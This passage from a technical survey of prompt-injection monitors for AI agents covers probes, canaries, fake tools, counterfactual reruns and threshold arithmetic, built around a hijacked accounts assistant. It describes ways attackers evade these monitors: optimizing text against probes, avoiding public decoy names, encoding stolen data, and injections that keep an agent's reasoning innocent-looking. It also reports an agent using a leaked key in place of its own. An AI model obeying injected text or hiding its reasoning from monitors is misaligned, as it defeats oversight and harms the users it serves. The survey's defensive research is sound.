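In the example, d is (1, 0) and w · d is −2, so u is (0, 5). An ordinary invoice now scores 0 and the poisoned one scores 10, so the total rises only when the attack arrives.

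Individual harmless segments still vary around the average, and these variations can add up by chance, so DART also removes the directions in which harmless segments vary most. On Qwen3-8B, correcting for the average raised the AUROC from 0.712 to 0.750 but produced false alarms in 20% of harmless runs. Removing one more direction raised the AUROC to 0.912 and eliminated the false alarms. Removing 16 directions in total raised it to 0.958. The removed directions mostly reflected how far the run had progressed, whether a segment came from the user or a tool, and which tool it was.

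To set the alarm threshold, the researchers choose a false-alarm budget b. They run the agent on harmless tasks, record the highest total in each run, and set the threshold so that a share b of the runs exceed it. With 40 runs and a budget of 10%, four would exceed it.

DART attributes each alarm to the segment with the highest score. In a test with injections, that segment was an injected one 78% to 83% of the time on five of six models, compared with 22% to 30% by chance. If the program took a checkpoint before opening each invoice, the attribution suggests which checkpoint to restore in a reset. But if DART attributes the alarm to an invoice that arrived after the real injection, the restored context will still contain the attack.

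### How well DART works

After an alarm, DART adds a reminder to the agent's context. The reminder quotes the suspicious segment and tells the agent not to follow it.

| Test | Attack | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-AgentRisk | A user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts | 100% | 12% | 84% → 25% |
| ASEval | Injections in otherwise harmless runs | 60–85% | 0% | 97% → 52% |
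| AgentDojo, Slack tasks | Injections | 70% of successful ones | 14% | 32% → 14% |

The first result is the best but the least relevant to prompt injection, because the attacker is the user. Its false-positive rate also ranged from 0% to 28% across models, although the budget for each was 10%. The 0% false-positive rate in the ASEval test comes from 40 harmless runs per model, which is too few to rule out a true rate of several percent.

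The ASEval attack success rates of 97% and 52% may be too high, because Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent's final response is not a refusal. An agent that ignored the injection and finished the user's task would apparently count as a success for the attacker. On the other hand, between 13% and 16% of the alarms in attacked runs came before the injection arrived, so they were false alarms counted as detections.

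On AgentDojo, DART caught every successful attack on Qwen3-32B but only a quarter of those on Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC across whole runs averaged 0.73. Judging one tool result at a time was easier. There, scoring the change in the hidden state gave an average AUROC of 0.925 in applications left out of training, compared with 0.884 for scoring the state itself. This supports TaskTracker's original idea of comparing the state before and after.

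On small models, the reminder sometimes made attacks more likely to succeed. In a separate test of attacks that steal data, it raised the attack success rate from 33% to 87% on Qwen3-8B and from 7% to 38% on Llama-3.1-8B. DART had detected the attacks, but the reminder quotes the attacker's words, and a weak model can follow the quotation as if it were its newest instruction. Larger models mostly treated it as an example of what to avoid.

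The researchers also tried two responses that don't rely on the model's understanding. Stopping the agent cut attack success to zero on flagged AgentDojo runs, but the agents completed at most 24% of the users' tasks. Replacing the suspicious tool result with a note that it had been withheld kept attack success at 9% or less on every model, while task completion ranged from zero to 71% depending on the model. Removing the attacker's text appears safer than leaving it in and trying to counter it.

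One experiment suggests that DART mostly detects injected instructions of any kind, rather than whether an agent has been swayed. The researchers put a harmless instruction in the same formatting as an attack, and their direction flagged it 98% of the time, compared with 100% for malicious instructions and zero for a long passage with no instruction. They also found a weaker signal related to harm. But when agents misused their tools without any injected text, the AUROC was only 0.65 to 0.71 on the more capable models. The researchers' explanation is that an injection is an outside event that changes the hidden state sharply, while a bad decision by the agent looks much like an ordinary one.

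### Probes that learn the wrong thing

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, October 2026) showed that a probe can score well on the usual test without detecting injections. Kale and Vishwanath applied Dong and colleagues' training method to six open models. The method takes its positive examples from moments when the agent has just read an injection, and its negative examples from other moments in the same attacked runs. The two groups therefore also differ in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read.

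To test how much these differences reveal, Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that uses only seven numbers, such as the step number, the number of messages so far and the length of the latest tool output. It has no access to the model or the words. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 on applications from its training data and 0.91 to 0.96 on new ones. Dong and colleagues reported scores in the same range, from 0.934 to 0.979. This doesn't prove that their probes rely on position and length, but the scores can't rule it out.

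The researchers then tested the probes on harmless cases that share these features with an attack. For the accounts assistant, the equivalents would be:

- a clean twin, which is the same moment in the same task, but with an invoice that has no hidden paragraph
- a look-alike, in which the hidden paragraph has the same formatting but contains only a harmless notice
- a harmless instruction to a person, such as "please quote the invoice number with your payment"

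At the default threshold of 0.5, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of clean twins, 98% of look-alikes and 90% of harmless instructions in familiar applications. A company could not rely on these alarms to decide when to reset its assistant, because real invoices contain many instructions meant for people.

However, the probes had learned something about injections. When Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with its clean twin, the standard probes tended to score the attack higher, with an AUROC of 0.87. TaskTracker is also less exposed to this criticism because it compares two states from the same point in a conversation. DART explicitly removes the effect of position, but it raised alarms on 98% of harmless instructions formatted like attacks, which suggests it would fail the look-alike test.

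Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, had found a similar problem in June, in an agent that uses websites by looking at screenshots. Their probe distinguished ordinary screenshots from ones with a malicious banner with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the banner's message with scrambled characters, keeping its size, position, font and color, and the probe couldn't tell the two banners apart (0.489). It did better when the replacement was a harmless instruction (0.718) or a colored rectangle without text (0.990). The probe seems to have learned mainly to detect banners with text. The study used one model and only 20 test runs, so the probe could still have a modest ability to detect what the message says, despite the score of 0.489.

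### Training with matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath propose including the difficult harmless cases in the training data. For each main attack, they added its clean twin and a look-alike as negative examples. They also added plain-text attacks and other moments from runs without attacks, so that the probe could not treat formatting as proof of an attack. None of the harmless instructions to people appeared in training.

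The table gives medians for the six models. The first four rows use the default threshold, and the last uses a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications.

| Share flagged | Standard, familiar applications | Matched, familiar applications | Standard, new applications | Matched, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
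| Harmless instructions to people | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Attacks that fooled the agent | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |

In familiar applications, the new data removed most of the false alarms without making the probe miss many more attacks. In new applications, false alarms stayed rare, but the probe missed many more plain-text attacks. Results also varied by model. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean twins, the matched probe caught clearly more attacks than the standard one on two of the six models.

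The choice of threshold can reverse the result. When the researchers set it using normal traffic from the new application, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that fooled the agent, and the matched probe caught 74%. A threshold that flags only 1% of normal tool outputs is higher than most clean twins' scores, which hides much of the standard probe's weakness. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to the default threshold, which AGRI uses.

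Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on the words of the latest tool output. It distinguished AgentDojo's attacks from matching clean versions at least as well as their probe did, but it was worse at catching plain-text attacks, and its threshold did not carry over to other applications. With a threshold set on the training applications, the classifier caught 38% of successful attacks in new ones, compared with 82% for the probe.

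The study's labels still mark whether injected text is present. The matched probe may also respond to the agent's reaction, since on four of the six models, most of the attacks it missed in new applications were ones the agent ignored. None of these studies has yet combined the strict clean-twin comparison with labels for whether the agent obeyed, which is the test that matters most for a reset.

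### Who can use these monitors

Only the organization running a model can read its hidden states. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) lists this as a shared limitation of BASIS, TaskTracker and the probes for agents, and proposes a detector that reads only the log of an agent's actions. A company that uses a model through an API has to rely on the provider's monitors or switch to an open model it can run itself.

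A company that rents a model may be able to get around this by running a small open model alongside it and probing that instead. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B read transcripts of other models' runs, then applied Qwen3-8B's own probe to its hidden states. This worked about as well as probing the original models. But the small model's states can show only that the transcript contains an injection, not whether the rented model has been swayed by it.

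Two large providers have put probes into production. Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath, who cite the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Google has added probes to production versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), but Kale and Vishwanath cite that work as an example of probes for risks other than prompt injection.

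Neither source gives a figure for how much the probes alone reduce successful injections. ClawSouls' blog post *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that the attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 "drops to ~0" when the model's own training is combined with prompt-injection probes and Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent.

An attacker who knows that a probe is in use can also optimize text so that the resulting hidden states look harmless.

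### Acting on an alarm

Deployed systems commonly use a fast detector as a first filter and send what it flags to a slower check, such as a second language model. This arrangement suits the accounts assistant. If a probe detects injected text in an invoice, the program can freeze the outbox and run the slower check without discarding the assistant's work. The program can then reset the assistant if the check finds that the next tool call serves the attacker, or if a probe trained on successful attacks also raises an alarm. How often the company can run these checks and where it should set the threshold both depend on how rare attacks are.

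Probes would probably miss a forged notice of new bank details. If the assistant believes the notice, it is still trying to do what the bookkeeper asked, so its hidden states may look almost the same as when it processes a genuine notice. DART's poor results on harmful actions without injected text also suggest this.

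## Tripwires and other checks on behavior

A company that rents its model through an API usually cannot read the model's hidden states, but it can see every tool call before carrying it out. It can therefore set tripwires, which raise an alarm when the agent does something that no legitimate task should require. For example, if the accounts assistant tries to log in with a fake password that the company planted as bait, that attempt alone is strong evidence of a hijacking, because the bookkeeper's request is unlikely to have prompted it. Many attacks never trigger a tripwire, so other monitors look for signs of hijacking in ordinary-looking calls by running the agent a second time or examining the sequence of its actions.

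### Fake credentials

A canary is a planted fake, such as a password, file or customer record, that nobody has a reason to use. The company could add an invented supplier to its supplier list. No invoice will come from that supplier, so an outgoing email that includes its name probably contains a copy of the list. The outbox can search for the name before releasing each email. If the attacker has the assistant encode the list first, the search will miss it. The company may then learn of the leak only when someone writes to the invented supplier, too late for a reset to help.

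A canary works only if it looks real, and attackers can often recognize template-made fakes by their prefix or length. Chauhan and Revankar, who built the CIFT probe, therefore also built a generator for fake credentials. It counts how often each character follows another in real credentials of a given format, adds random noise to the counts to limit the influence of any one real credential, and produces new strings from the noisy counts.

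Suppose the agent's context contains m real credentials and k fake ones, and the attacker takes one at random. The chance of taking a fake is k/(m + k). If the detector misses a leaked fake with probability β, the chance of an alarm is:

k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

With two real credentials, six fakes and a miss rate of 5%, the chance of detection is 6/8 × 0.95, or 71%. Twelve fakes would raise it to 81%, and no number of fakes could raise it above 95%.

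The formula holds only if the attacker cannot tell which credentials are real, and an agent's context often contains clues. If a note there matches one password to the payment system, the attacker can write an injection that requests "the password you use for payments". The attacker doesn't need to see the note, because the agent has read it. Suppose such clues identify a real credential nine times in ten and the attacker guesses the rest of the time. The chance of an alarm then falls to a tenth of 71%, or about 7%. If the clues always work, the chance is zero no matter how many fakes the company plants.

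In Chauhan and Revankar's design, the software that executes tool calls stores the labels that match credentials to tools, and the model cannot read those labels. A company could go further and keep the real credentials out of the context, leaving none there to steal. Then m is zero, and the formula gives 95%.

In tests on public attack prompts, searching the agent's output for canaries caught only 30% of attacks but raised no false alarms. Canaries are therefore most useful as an extra check that rarely interrupts legitimate work.

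### Fake tools

A defender can also give the agent a fake tool. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, describes a detector with five of them, including "admin_shell" and "system_key_dump". No legitimate task needs these tools, so Munirathinam argues that a program can treat any call to one as a confirmed injection, with "one hundred percent precision". (Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks.)

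The evidence for this claim is 20 unit tests, which feed sample inputs to the detector and check its response. They show that the detector recognizes a call to a fake tool, but they can't show why an agent would make one. An agent that hasn't been hijacked might do so because it is confused or overeager. For example, the accounts assistant might get a "permission denied" error when it opens the ledger, find "admin_shell" in its list of tools and try that instead. The detector also raises an alarm when a text merely mentions a fake tool's name, as an article about the detector would.

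Fake tools probably miss most attacks, too. The attacker behind the fraudulent invoice needs only the ledger, payment and email tools, which the assistant already has. The fake tools' five default names are also public, so an attacker can avoid them unless the company chooses its own.

### Bait that caught a legitimate agent

An experiment with decoy credentials produced a false alarm of this kind in November 2026. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) instructed small open models to steal records from a mock web service, so the agents were attackers from the start rather than assistants hijacked by an injection.

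In an early trial, Ghifiardi placed decoys around the service but also left a real key exposed on a debugging page. The model ignored the decoys, found the real key and stole the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then put the bait where the real key had been, and compared three versions of the page in 20 sessions each:

| Debugging page | Sessions with stolen records | Sessions in which the service cut off the attacker |
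|---|---|---|
| Exposes the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 |
| Shows a fake key | 0 | 19 |

The fake key prevented no theft beyond what removing the page had already prevented, but it let the service identify the attacker and block them for 15 minutes. In a separate test with a decoy login, the service refused the attacker's next request within about 0.3 seconds of the login attempt, while all 100 requests from another client went through.

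Ghifiardi later ran several attackers alongside one legitimate agent. That agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it read the debugging page, used the "leaked" key instead and lost its access. In another run, a legitimate agent saw the fake key and ignored it. The models had 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters, and stronger ones may make this mistake less often. Still, one case disproves the claim that only attackers take bait. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block.

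The 19 detections in 20 sessions are weak evidence about hijacked assistants, because Ghifiardi's attackers had to find a key, while the accounts assistant already has working access to email and payments. A hijacked assistant may never look for passwords, so a fake entry in the supplier list is likely to catch more than a fake password file.

### Repeating the step without the user's request

When an injected paragraph makes a bookkeeper's AI assistant email out a supplier list, that tool call hardly depends on what the bookkeeper asked for. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, MELON runs the model again on the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as to summarize the content and follow any instructions in it. If the second run proposes nearly the same call, the call probably did not depend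 on the user's request, and MELON stops the agent before the call takes effect.

The two runs may reach the same call at different times. The real agent might finish the bookkeeper's task before starting the attacker's, while the second run goes straight to the attacker's. MELON therefore compares each proposed call with every call the second run has made so far. It uses a language model to convert the calls into lists of numbers and counts two calls as a match if their similarity exceeds 0.8, where 1 means identical. For emails, it compares the recipients and ignores the wording.

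MELON raises no alarm if the agent reads an injection but ignores it, because the attacker's call then appears only in the second run. MELON is therefore a better trigger for a reset than a probe that responds to any injected text.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, MELON reduced the average success rate of four types of attack from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also wrongly flagged nine of 97 harmless tasks (9.3%) as attacks, and the agent completed 68% of harmless tasks instead of 80%. Repeating the user's request in the agent's prompt raised completion to 76% and attack success to 0.32%. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, although the two runs can happen at the same time.

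In all nine false alarms, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider these alarms justified because such requests are risky. But the accounts assistant's normal work is similar. An invoice specifies an amount and an account, so the second run may propose the same payment as the real one. MELON would then stop the assistant over a genuine invoice.

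Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 48, the attacker wanted to influence the agent's written reply, for instance to persuade the user to buy something expensive. MELON missed these because it checks only tool calls. In ten others, the agent already had some of the information the attacker wanted but looked it up again in the second run, so the tool calls in the two runs did not match.

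The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee for a version that uses many different neutral requests and averages their similarity scores. If a harmless call has an expected score of 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the chance of a false alarm with n requests is at most:

e^(−2n(0.5 − 0.3)²)

For 100 requests, this gives 0.034% (the paper reports 0.018%). But the system would need 100 extra model runs at every step. The bound also assumes the scores are independent, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same text each time.

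### Repeating the step with weaker outside text

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the test. It keeps the user's request, weakens the outside text and checks whether the agent still makes the call. A language model can rewrite each tool result in up to three ways: turning structured data into ordinary sentences, changing instructions into third-person reports and toning down claims that an action is necessary. For the accounts assistant, an order to pay a new account today might become a remark that the invoice requests payment to a new account.

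AttriGuard gives its second run the agent's actual earlier actions and changes only the outside text. If the second run started from the beginning, small differences in planning could build up and look like signs of an attack. The real agent continues to work from the original text, so a bad rewrite can't corrupt a payment amount.

If the second run makes the same call, AttriGuard lets the real call through. If it uses the same tool with different arguments, another language model judges whether the real call still serves the user's request. Otherwise, AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

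He and colleagues define the influence that AttriGuard looks for as the control effect of the outside text on a call c:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of the call with the original text, and p₀(c) is its probability when the text can still inform the agent but not steer it. Suppose the probability that the assistant emails out the supplier list falls from 0.9 to 0.01 when the text can't steer the assistant. The control effect is log 90, or about 4.5. If the probability of an ordinary payment falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, the effect is about 0.12. Commercial APIs generally do not provide these probabilities, so AttriGuard relies on whether the call appears in a single additional run.

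In tests with four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, AttriGuard stopped every attack with fixed wording. It reduced performance on harmless tasks by about 3% and roughly doubled the number of tokens. An attacker that knew how the defense worked and revised its text after each attempt succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defenses that had worked well against the fixed attacks.

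These figures leave out 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases. In some, the attacker's goal needs no tool call. In others, the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in outside text, as in "complete the to-do list in this file".

A notice of new bank details would probably cause opposite errors in MELON and AttriGuard. The agent could attempt the payment even without the bookkeeper's request, so MELON might block it when the notice is genuine. The agent could also still attempt the payment after AttriGuard rewrites the notice, because a neutral statement that the supplier has a new account is reason enough to pay that account. AttriGuard might then allow the payment when the notice is forged.

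### Tracing where a call came from

Running the model twice at every step takes a lot of compute. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) instead records whether each argument in a tool call, such as a recipient or an account number, came from the user's request, a trusted source such as the company's contact list, or an untrusted one such as an email.

A small classifier trained on earlier runs then allows the call, blocks it or marks it as uncertain. For uncertain calls, the system checks the values against a list from past legitimate runs. A language model judges any calls that are still unresolved. On the researchers' own benchmark, only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model, so the checks added an average of about 0.07 seconds per run.

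On this benchmark, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacks and 3.6% of harmless runs. It did much worse on the original tasks from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, where it blocked 90.9% of attacks and 35.6% of harmless runs. Users in those tasks often tell the agent to take details such as an account number from a file. The classifier was trained mostly on requests that state such details directly, so it tends to classify this as an injection.

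A version with simple rules instead of a trained classifier did better, blocking 93.2% of attacks and 12.9% of harmless runs when the researchers fitted it to some of these tasks and tested it on the rest. The paper's headline result, that Agent-Sentry blocks 94.3% of attacks and allows 95.1% of harmless runs, is a poor guide to new tasks because the researchers fitted and tested the rules on the same runs.

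Agent-Sentry also depends on the agent to report where each value came from, and a hijacked agent may report falsely. The system catches some errors by comparing the reports with the source texts. The accounts assistant most needs to detect a fake invoice that looks real except for the account number, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the language model will not reliably catch one.

### Finding the text behind a call

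*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's attention weights to find the three short passages that most influenced a proposed call, and keeps about 200 tokens around each. A monitor model then reads these passages along with the user's request, the proposed call and a set of written rules. One rule defines an injection as text meant to take control away from the user's task, and another exempts instructions that the task requires. A separate open model can supply the attention weights, so AgentWatcher also works with a rented agent whose own weights are unavailable.

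In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o-mini, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 73% to 71%. Each check took 8.2 seconds, so Wang and colleagues recommend checking only risky calls, such as shell commands.

AgentWatcher can raise an alarm even when the agent is behaving well. In one example from the paper, the agent proposed a harmless date lookup, but the monitor still reported an injection because the text that led to the call included an instruction to transfer money. An alarm like this is a reason to quarantine the text but not to reset the agent.

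### Tuning when and how the monitor intervenes

A monitor model that judges every step can block too much legitimate work. *HARDE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the job into three parts: a trigger that decides which calls need checking, a monitor that judges them, and a feedback module that helps the monitored agent continue after a block. An AI agent tests changes to each part separately, then improves the system by revising one part at a time.

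On AgentDyn, where the attacks arrive in tool results, the tuned system prevented 98.4% of attacks and the agent completed 93.7% of the users' tasks. Without a defense, 86.9% of attacks failed and the agent completed 92.5% of the tasks. All of these runs contained attacks, so they can't be used to measure a false-positive rate.

On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of long tasks with a hidden harmful objective, HARDE completed 50% of tasks safely, but only 15% without its feedback module. On the harder benchmarks, guidance developed with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the monitor worked much less well with the smaller Qwen3-8B, so a company that switches monitor models may need to tune the system again.

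### Adding up small leaks

An attacker can leak a secret in pieces that look harmless individually. NIMBUS, another monitor from Chauhan and Revankar, keeps a running estimate of how much an agent's replies have revealed. After each reply, a small model tries to pick out the real secret from 17 candidates. If it gives the real secret a probability p, the reply scores:

log₂(17p) bits

A reply that reveals nothing leaves the model guessing, so p is 1/17 and the score is zero. A reply that fully reveals the secret gives a p of 1 and a score of 4.09 bits. NIMBUS adds up the scores and blocks the reply that brings the total to ten bits.

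Reaching that limit takes at least three replies, so NIMBUS can't catch a secret that leaks all at once. Chauhan and Revankar tested it on 50 synthetic 20-turn conversations in which the secret leaked slowly. NIMBUS detected 90% of the leaks, on average at the ninth turn, and made no false blocks. Llama Guard, a filter that judged each reply separately, detected 12%.

NIMBUS mostly missed conversations in which the leaks came early and ended before the total reached the limit. Even when it works, it acts after some of the secret has leaked, and an attacker can reset the total by starting a new conversation. The prototype also does not check the arguments of tool calls, so it would not detect the accounts assistant emailing the supplier list one name at a time.

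### Reading the log afterward

DriftNet, from Pinjari and Saint-Germain, reads the log of a run and cannot block actions, but its labels can guide a reset. It marks each step as harmless, as the point where an injection entered, as hijacked, or as containing an injection that the agent resisted. If step 2 is marked as the entry point and steps 4 and 5 as hijacked, the company knows to return to a checkpoint from before step 2 and undo the actions taken in steps 4 and 5.

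A small neural network processes the text of all the steps together, along with four measurements that show whether the agent's actions involve email addresses or websites outside the user's known contacts. These measurements would help it detect the supplier list going to a stranger, but they don't cover bank account numbers.

In 1,722 test runs, DriftNet flagged 98.5% of hijacked runs and 1.5% of ordinary harmless ones. It flagged 2.9% of harmless runs designed to look like attacks, and none of the 218 runs in which the agent resisted an injection. It identified the exact entry point in 98.7% of attacked runs. It did worst on attacks in which the agent waited several steps before obeying, catching 93.2% of them.

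These results may not carry over to real agents. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, generated all the runs, and none was longer than 11 steps. A program could also tell hijacked runs from the rest with 86% accuracy just by looking up which fictional user and organization a run involved. DriftNet cannot use this accidental clue through its four measurements, but it might through the text it reads.

DriftNet also uses later steps to interpret earlier ones. On an unfinished run, it would have less evidence and would probably make more mistakes.

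### Comparing the monitors

The monitors faced different models and attacks, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Monitor | What it examines | When it acts | Attack results | Cost to harmless work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | A second run without the user's request | Before the call | 0.24% succeed | False alarms on 9.3% of tasks |
| AttriGuard | A second run with weaker outside text | Before the call | 0% succeed with fixed wording, 6.6% with revision | About 3% lower performance |
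| Agent-Sentry | The source of each argument | Before the call | 96.8% blocked on its own benchmark, 90.9% on others | 3.6% of runs blocked on its own benchmark, 35.6% on others |
| AgentWatcher | The text behind a call | Before the call | At most 1% succeed | Completion falls by 2 percentage points |
| HARDE | Selected calls and their context | Before the call | 1.6% succeed | Not measured in these attacked runs |
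| NIMBUS | All replies so far | After part of the secret has leaked | 90% detected | No false blocks |
| DriftNet | The log | After the actions | 98.5% detected | 1.5% of ordinary runs flagged, 2.9% of look-alikes |

A fall in completed tasks doesn't measure the false-positive rate, because an agent can recover from a wrongly blocked call and still finish its task. False alarms would be more disruptive if each alarm triggered a full reset.

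### When reasoning becomes harder to read

Many monitors also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which DriftNet's logs include at every step. If the accounts assistant writes that it should send out the supplier list because of an instruction in an invoice, the monitor can easily detect the hijacking.

But a model may not write down its real reasons, and an injection could tell an agent to keep its reasoning innocent-looking. Asking the agent to explain itself is no safer, because a hijacked model can invent a justification for a harmful call, as He and colleagues warn. If future models solve more problems without visible reasoning, monitors will also have less to read. A monitor can still treat a mention of the attacker's goal as a strong warning, but it should not dismiss an alarm just because the reasoning looks normal.

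MELON and Agent-Sentry's classifier can work without the agent's reasoning because they examine tool calls. A company can find out how much its monitor depends on reasoning by deleting the reasoning from recorded attacks and counting how many the monitor still catches.

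## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

Most monitors give each step or tool output a score, and the company must choose the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more hijackings but interrupts more harmless work. The best setting depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Nearly everything the accounts assistant reads is harmless, so even an accurate monitor may raise mostly false alarms.

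### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor checks a million tool outputs, 0.1% of which contain an injection. It detects 95% of the injections and has a false-positive rate of 1%. A slower second check then examines everything the monitor flags, keeping 95% of the true alarms but only 5% of the false ones.

| Stage | Injected outputs | Harmless outputs | Share that are injected |
|---|---|---|---|
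| All tool outputs | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Outputs the monitor flags | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Outputs the second check also flags | About 900 | About 500 | 64% |

The monitor flags only 1% of harmless outputs, but there are 999 harmless outputs for every injected one. Statisticians call the share of outputs that are injected, here 0.1%, the base rate, and ignoring it is the base-rate fallacy.

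Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies this argument to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small network that records a million log entries a day, of which 20 come from break-ins. Even if a detector caught every break-in, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The detection rate affects that share much less. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught only 70% of break-ins would still have 58% real alarms.

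### How rare injections are

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched about 197,000 real resumes for text hidden from human readers (*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, 2026). About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence screening software. In more than 90% of these, the text was only extra content such as a list of skills. Explicit instructions to a language model appeared in roughly 0.04% to 0.11% of resumes.

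Injections appear to be much rarer on the web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 known injection phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. At that rate, about one in 1,300 alarms from the example monitor would be real. The true rate of injections is higher, because the search could not find those worded differently.

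Zhang and colleagues also tested existing detectors on 10,000 resumes, of which 100 contained hidden text. DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100, but only 0.9% of its alarms were real, slightly less than the 1% expected from picking resumes at random. Meta's Prompt Guard wrongly flagged only about six of the 9,900 clean resumes, but it caught just five of the 100 with hidden text, so more than half of its alarms were false. The test was hard for both detectors because most of the hidden text contained no instructions.

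A second check works best when it uses different evidence from the first. Zhang and colleagues built one detector that looks for tiny or invisible text and another that compares a picture of the page with the text a computer extracts from it. They reviewed 100 resumes that both detectors had flagged, and all 100 contained hidden text meant to manipulate screening. Of the resumes that only one detector had flagged, 60% of those flagged by the first and 48% of those flagged by the second contained such text.

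### How errors add up over a task

A false-positive rate that looks small for one output can interrupt a large share of tasks. If the rate is f and a harmless task has n outputs, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless outputs, it interrupts 26% of harmless tasks with 30 outputs. At 0.1%, it interrupts 3% of those tasks, but 26% of harmless tasks with 300 outputs.

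The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, but they probably cluster. For example, one supplier might print "ignore any previous invoice" on every bill and trigger an alarm each time. The monitor would interrupt fewer tasks than the formula predicts, but it would interrupt the same ones repeatedly. A reset alone would not help, because the restarted assistant would read the same invoice and trigger the same alarm.

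### When an alarm justifies a reset

Even if most alarms are false, it can still make sense to act on them. Let p be the probability that the agent is hijacked, C the cost of an unneeded reset, and L the loss that a reset would still prevent. Resetting costs C if the agent is fine, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Continuing loses L if the agent is hijacked, so its expected cost is p × L. The company should reset when:

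p × L > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose an unneeded reset costs the company $4 in computing and delay, and a needed one saves a $2,000 payment. The threshold is then a 4/2,004, or about 0.2%, probability that the reset is needed. At that threshold, one reset in 501 is needed, and the other 500 cost $2,000 in total, the same amount the needed one saves. When resets are this cheap, it can be worth acting on alarms even if nearly all of them are false.

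The rule requires a probability, but a detector's score usually isn't one. Suppose a company trains a probe on equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. An output that scores 0.9 is then nine times as likely to come from an attack as from a harmless case. But when only 0.1% of outputs are attacks, an output with the same score has about a 0.9% probability of coming from an attack.

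The probability of a hijacking is lower still, because the agent may read an injection and ignore it. In the example, 8.7% of the monitor's alarms are triggered by real injections. If the agent obeys 3.77% of injections, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's tests, the chance of a hijacking after an alarm is 0.33%, which is enough to justify a $4 reset. If the agent obeys only 0.21%, the rate for GPT-6 Astra, the chance is 0.018%, and a reset would cost more than it saves. Even if the second check agrees, the chance rises only to 0.14%. These figures assume that the monitor and second check catch obeyed and ignored injections equally often. With a model this resistant, the company needs evidence of what the agent is doing before resetting it.

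A second check isn't always worthwhile either. Per million outputs, the check in the example avoids about 9,490 unneeded resets, saving $38,000. It also dismisses about 48 true alarms, which would cost $95,000 if every injection led to a $2,000 loss. Ignoring the cost of running it, the check saves money only if the agent obeys fewer than about 40% of injections, a condition current models easily meet.

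### Where the rule breaks down

The $4 figure applies to a short task with a recent checkpoint. If a reset would discard $500 worth of work, the threshold rises to 20%. Frequent checkpoints keep the threshold low by limiting how much work a reset discards.

L can also shrink before the alarm goes off. Once the attacker has the payment and the supplier list, the reset can prevent only further harm. If preventing that harm is worth $4, the threshold is 50%. The company would still want to investigate, but rolling back the assistant might achieve little.

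If L is very large, the rule can require a reset whether or not the monitor raises an alarm. In the example, an output that raises no alarm still has a 0.005% chance of containing an injection. If every injection led to a loss of more than about $79,000, the company would have to reset after every output. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar outcome in AI systems that review code. When the threshold treated both kinds of error as equally bad, the systems accepted 58% to 68% of proposed changes. When it treated wrongly accepting a change as ten times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, every version rejected every change. Rejecting everything is correct when a reviewer cannot separate good changes from bad ones well enough. For the accounts assistant, the equivalent would be taking away the tool that could cause such a loss or requiring a person's approval.

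The rule also treats each alarm separately, but people who see many false alarms start to ignore them. Axelsson cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators would lose faith in a system whose alarms were false half the time.

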